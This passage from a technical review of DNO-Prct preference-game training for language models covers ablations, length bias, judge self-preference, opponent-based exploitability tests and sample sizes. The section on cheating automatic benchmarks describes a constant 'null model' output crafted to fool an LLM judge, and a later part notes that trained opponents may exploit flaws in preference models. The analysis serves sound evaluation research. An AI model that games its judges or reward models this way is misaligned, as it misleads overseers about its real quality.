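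Llama's responses grew by about 70%, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. A few extreme outputs account for part of Llama's increase. Its median response was 2,796 characters long, and about 5% of its responses reached or nearly reached the generation limit. This growth would be expected if the models had learned that the annotator favours long answers, but it doesn't prove that they did.

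In other runs, a larger open-weight model from the student's own family replaced GPT-4o as the annotator. Llama then reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, keeping 62% of its original gain, and Mistral reached 16.3%, keeping 82%. These runs show that the rating step does not need a proprietary model. They are weaker evidence about the whole procedure, because the researchers did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers, and GPT-4o remained the judge.

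A three-round run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's answers and half to rate responses. It also took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 140 to 180 GPU-hours. The researchers kept the GPU time low by training small adapter matrices instead of all the model's weights.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

The next table shows Llama's results against GPT-4o when Tsai and colleagues changed one part of the procedure. The last column is the length-controlled score minus the raw score.

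| Variant | LC | Raw | Average length | Effect of length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 | +2.1 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 | −3.9 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 | −6.8 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 | −0.6 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 | −6.6 |

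Each change lowers the length-controlled score by six to nine points, and the researchers recommend keeping the full procedure. The raw scores support this much less, since four of the five are within about one point of each other. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the length adjustment. The adjustment is meant to offset the advantage of long answers, but here it raises the score of the model with the longest answers and lowers the scores of models with much shorter answers the most. Because the adjustment is a regression, a few extremely long outputs may distort it. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated it for responses of this length.

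The variant without earlier pairs also started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from that same checkpoint, it scored 3.5 points lower before the adjustment and 9.9 points lower after it.

Differences between implementations are about as large as these effects. The full procedure scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the ablation set-up and 37.7% in a separate pipeline that limited the number of updates. The code and settings differed, so this spread of almost eight points does not measure random variation, but it does make a gap of six to nine points between single runs hard to interpret.

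The number of student responses per prompt made little difference. With one, three, five and seven responses, the length-controlled scores were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. With one response, every training pair compares the student with the teacher, and there were only a tenth as many pairs as with five. Comparing the student's responses with each other, the part of the procedure closest to the preference game, therefore made no measurable difference in these runs.

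Raising the minimum rating gap from one point to five reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the scores stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

### Where practice leaves the theory

The target in theoretical DNO, σ(Δ), never exceeds 0.73, where Δ is the difference between two responses' win rates against the current policy. The DPO loss in DNO-Prct uses a target of 1. Rosset and colleagues reconcile the two by multiplying the win rates by a constant c, which changes the target to σ(cΔ) and the prediction to σ(c h_t/η). The loss still has its minimum at h_t = ηΔ, the exact update. With c = 10, a pair with Δ = 0.5 has a target of 0.993, but one with Δ = 0.1 still has a target of only 0.73. A larger c would bring the second pair's target closer to 1 but worsen the bound on estimation error, so they keep only pairs with a large Δ.

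The two losses lead to different policies, even though a target of 0.993 is close to 1. If u = c h_t/η, which is the quantity βh in the DPO loss, the losses differ by only 0.0067u, so they are nearly equal early in training, when u is small. The loss with target 0.993 has its minimum at u = 5, while the DPO loss keeps falling as u grows. In practice, stopping after one pass limits u, which the theory does not describe.

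Using ratings also departs from the exact method. A two-point gap on a rubric has no known relation to Δ. The exact method responds to cycles because a response's win rate changes as the policy changes, whereas a rubric score has no built-in dependence on the policy. Each prompt also receives only one set of six ratings, which always form a ranking, perhaps with ties, so the pairs for a prompt cannot contain a cycle even if the annotator's direct comparisons would. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

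Nor did they evaluate the mixture of checkpoints that the convergence theorem covers, although this would have been easy with only three.

### Judges that favour related models

GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training responses, judged the final models and served as one of their opponents. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from GPT-4o favouring responses that resemble its own.

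Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students. Their leakage score, computed for a pair of judges, is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, averaged over the two students. If the two judges' average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means the related judge gives the student a 61.8% win rate and the other gives it 38.2%.

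With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair but about zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. The score was 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo would not make the judge fully independent.

Tsai and colleagues cite the figure of about 24% as a warning about their own results, but it comes from students that imitated the judge's answers. When Li and colleagues used DPO, with the judge's model supplying only the preference labels, the score fell to 5.2%. DNO-Prct uses both kinds of signal, answers and preference labels. GPT-4o's answer was the winner in 51% of Llama's training pairs in the first round and 28% in the third. The leakage in these runs may lie between 5.2% and about 24%, but nobody has measured it.

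Judges can also make mistakes that no person would make. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. Simple appeals for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons, but a text crafted to confuse the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a raw win rate of 76.9%. The raw rate implies that, in a preference game with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo's own answers have an exploitability of at least 0.27, although a person would see that the winning text does not answer the instruction. There is no evidence that the DNO-Prct models learned such tricks. The result matters more for a test that trains an opponent, because training will reinforce any text that wins.

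### Training an opponent

A direct way to look for a policy's weaknesses is to freeze it and train a second model to beat it. With one player fixed, the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the win rate against the frozen policy. If the trained opponent wins a share w of comparisons on new prompts, then, apart from sampling error,

exploitability ≥ w − 1/2.

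This is only a lower bound because exploitability is defined against the strongest possible opponent. The trained opponent may have stopped improving too early, may never have sampled the responses that would win, or may be too small to write them. A high w therefore shows that the policy is exploitable, but a w near one half could mean either that the policy is strong or that the opponent is weak.

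In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined reinforcement learning with search and checked how much of the duality gap such opponents miss in games where the exact gap is known.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exact gap | Gap found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | trained agent | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | trained agent | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
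| Heads-up poker | random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| Heads-up poker | always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

The opponent missed almost a third of the gap even against a simple policy that always calls. A hand-written poker method found 99% of the gap against that policy but only 65% against random moves. A test should therefore use several kinds of opponent and report the most successful one. The final measurement should use prompts that were not used to choose that opponent, since the best of several noisy results is likely to be an overestimate.

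The same study shows that ordinary matches are not enough to measure an agent's worst-case loss. In Leduc poker, the trained agent lost to a strong player by 0.72 per game, but its average worst-case loss was 2.39.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea by training opponents against successive checkpoints of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding game. The opponents' average reward fell from about 1.0 against an early checkpoint to about 0.25 against later ones. A similar curve for a language model would show whether further self-play makes the policy harder to exploit, provided that every opponent has the same training budget. Comparisons between methods need the same care, because a model that trained opponents beat 58% of the time could still be more exploitable than one they beat 62% of the time.

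Researchers can train an opponent against a preference model and then ask people to compare its responses with the frozen policy's. The share of the opponent's responses that people prefer gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability under human preferences, because the bound holds for any preference function, whatever signal trained the opponent. If the opponent wins 75% of comparisons according to the model but 50% according to people, it has probably found a flaw in the model.

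### Requirements and where they come from

No published study combines all the elements of a convincing test. Some of the requirements below come from researchers' own lists of missing controls, and others are inferences from the evidence.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| A judge unrelated to the annotator and teacher | Tsai and colleagues; supported by Li and colleagues |
| Comparisons at matched length | Tsai and colleagues |
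| Checks on standard capability tests | Tsai and colleagues |
| Repeated training runs | Tsai and colleagues |
| A sweep of β at a fixed rating gap | Tsai and colleagues |
| Baselines with matched data and updates | Tsai and colleagues |
| Equal tuning and total compute for every method | Inference |
| Human judgements | Tsai and colleagues note their absence; applying them to a trained opponent is an inference |
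| An opponent trained to beat the final model | Timbers and colleagues, for games; its use here is an inference |
| A preference source with measured cycles | Inference |
| Enough independent comparisons | Inference from sampling error |

Equal tuning matters because win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points between the two learning rates that Tsai and colleagues tried. A full-scale test should try the same number of settings for each method and score them on prompts that the final evaluation doesn't use. It should also give each method equal compute, counting generated responses and annotator calls as well as updates. Tsai and colleagues also propose, but did not run, a control that trains offline DPO on the pairs from DNO-Prct's first round with the same number of updates. This would show whether sampling new responses in later rounds adds anything.

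Running the β sweep at both a small and a large minimum rating gap would test the rescaling argument. For a given step size η, β equals c/η, and a larger gap in win rates allows a smaller c. If ratings track win rates, the best β should fall as the minimum rating gap rises.

Matched length means comparing answers of similar length, for example by giving both models the same limit, instead of relying on a regression to correct for a fivefold difference. Capability tests should include mathematics because GSM8K scores fell in the original run.

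A full-scale test should also compare every trained model with every other. Xu and colleagues found that changing the fixed opponent could change the ranking of models. A round-robin tournament raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### Preferences that can separate the methods

Without cycles, the equilibrium and the highest-reward policy usually coincide, so even a perfect test could not show an advantage for solving the game. Researchers would first need to collect several responses per prompt, have the same annotators judge every pair more than once, and keep only the cycles that persist. They could then compare prompts that have stable cycles among the best responses with prompts where one response beats all the others.

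The theory predicts that the game-based method's advantage will be concentrated on the first group. An equal advantage on both groups would point to another cause, such as a better loss function or better tuning.

Separating the groups also reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose 5% of prompts have such cycles and the method gains 10 points on only those prompts. The overall gain is then half a point. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 38,000 comparisons, while measuring the gain on the cyclic prompts to within 10 points takes about 100. A random set of 805 prompts would contain only about 40 cyclic ones, so the test set has to include more on purpose.

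### How many comparisons and training runs

For a win rate near one half, the standard error from n independent comparisons is √(0.25/n). With 805 prompts it is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. To reduce the margin to one point, set

1.96 √(0.25/n) = 0.01,

which gives n ≈ 9,600. This applies to two models that meet directly. If each model instead plays a common opponent on its own set of prompts, both errors contribute to the difference, and each model needs about 19,200 comparisons. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this number.

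Sampling more answers to the same prompts is less effective than adding new prompts, because results on the same prompt are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, twelve comparisons on each of 805 prompts (9,660 in total) provide about as much information as 3,000 independent comparisons.

Adding prompts also can't remove the variation between training runs, which nobody has measured for DNO-Prct. If its standard deviation were two points, the difference between two methods with one run each would have a standard error of 2.8 points from this source alone. Eight runs per method would reduce that standard error to one point, giving a 95% margin of about two points.

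Two methods with eight runs each require 16 training runs, and training two opponents against each final model adds 32. If each of these 48 runs uses the resources that Tsai and colleagues report, the total is about 6,700 to 8,600 GPU-hours before any tuning, plus about six million API calls if a proprietary model does the annotation. Three rounds may also be too few for the theory to matter. COMAL and INPO differed clearly only late in runs that took up to about 1,700 GPU-hours each, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.
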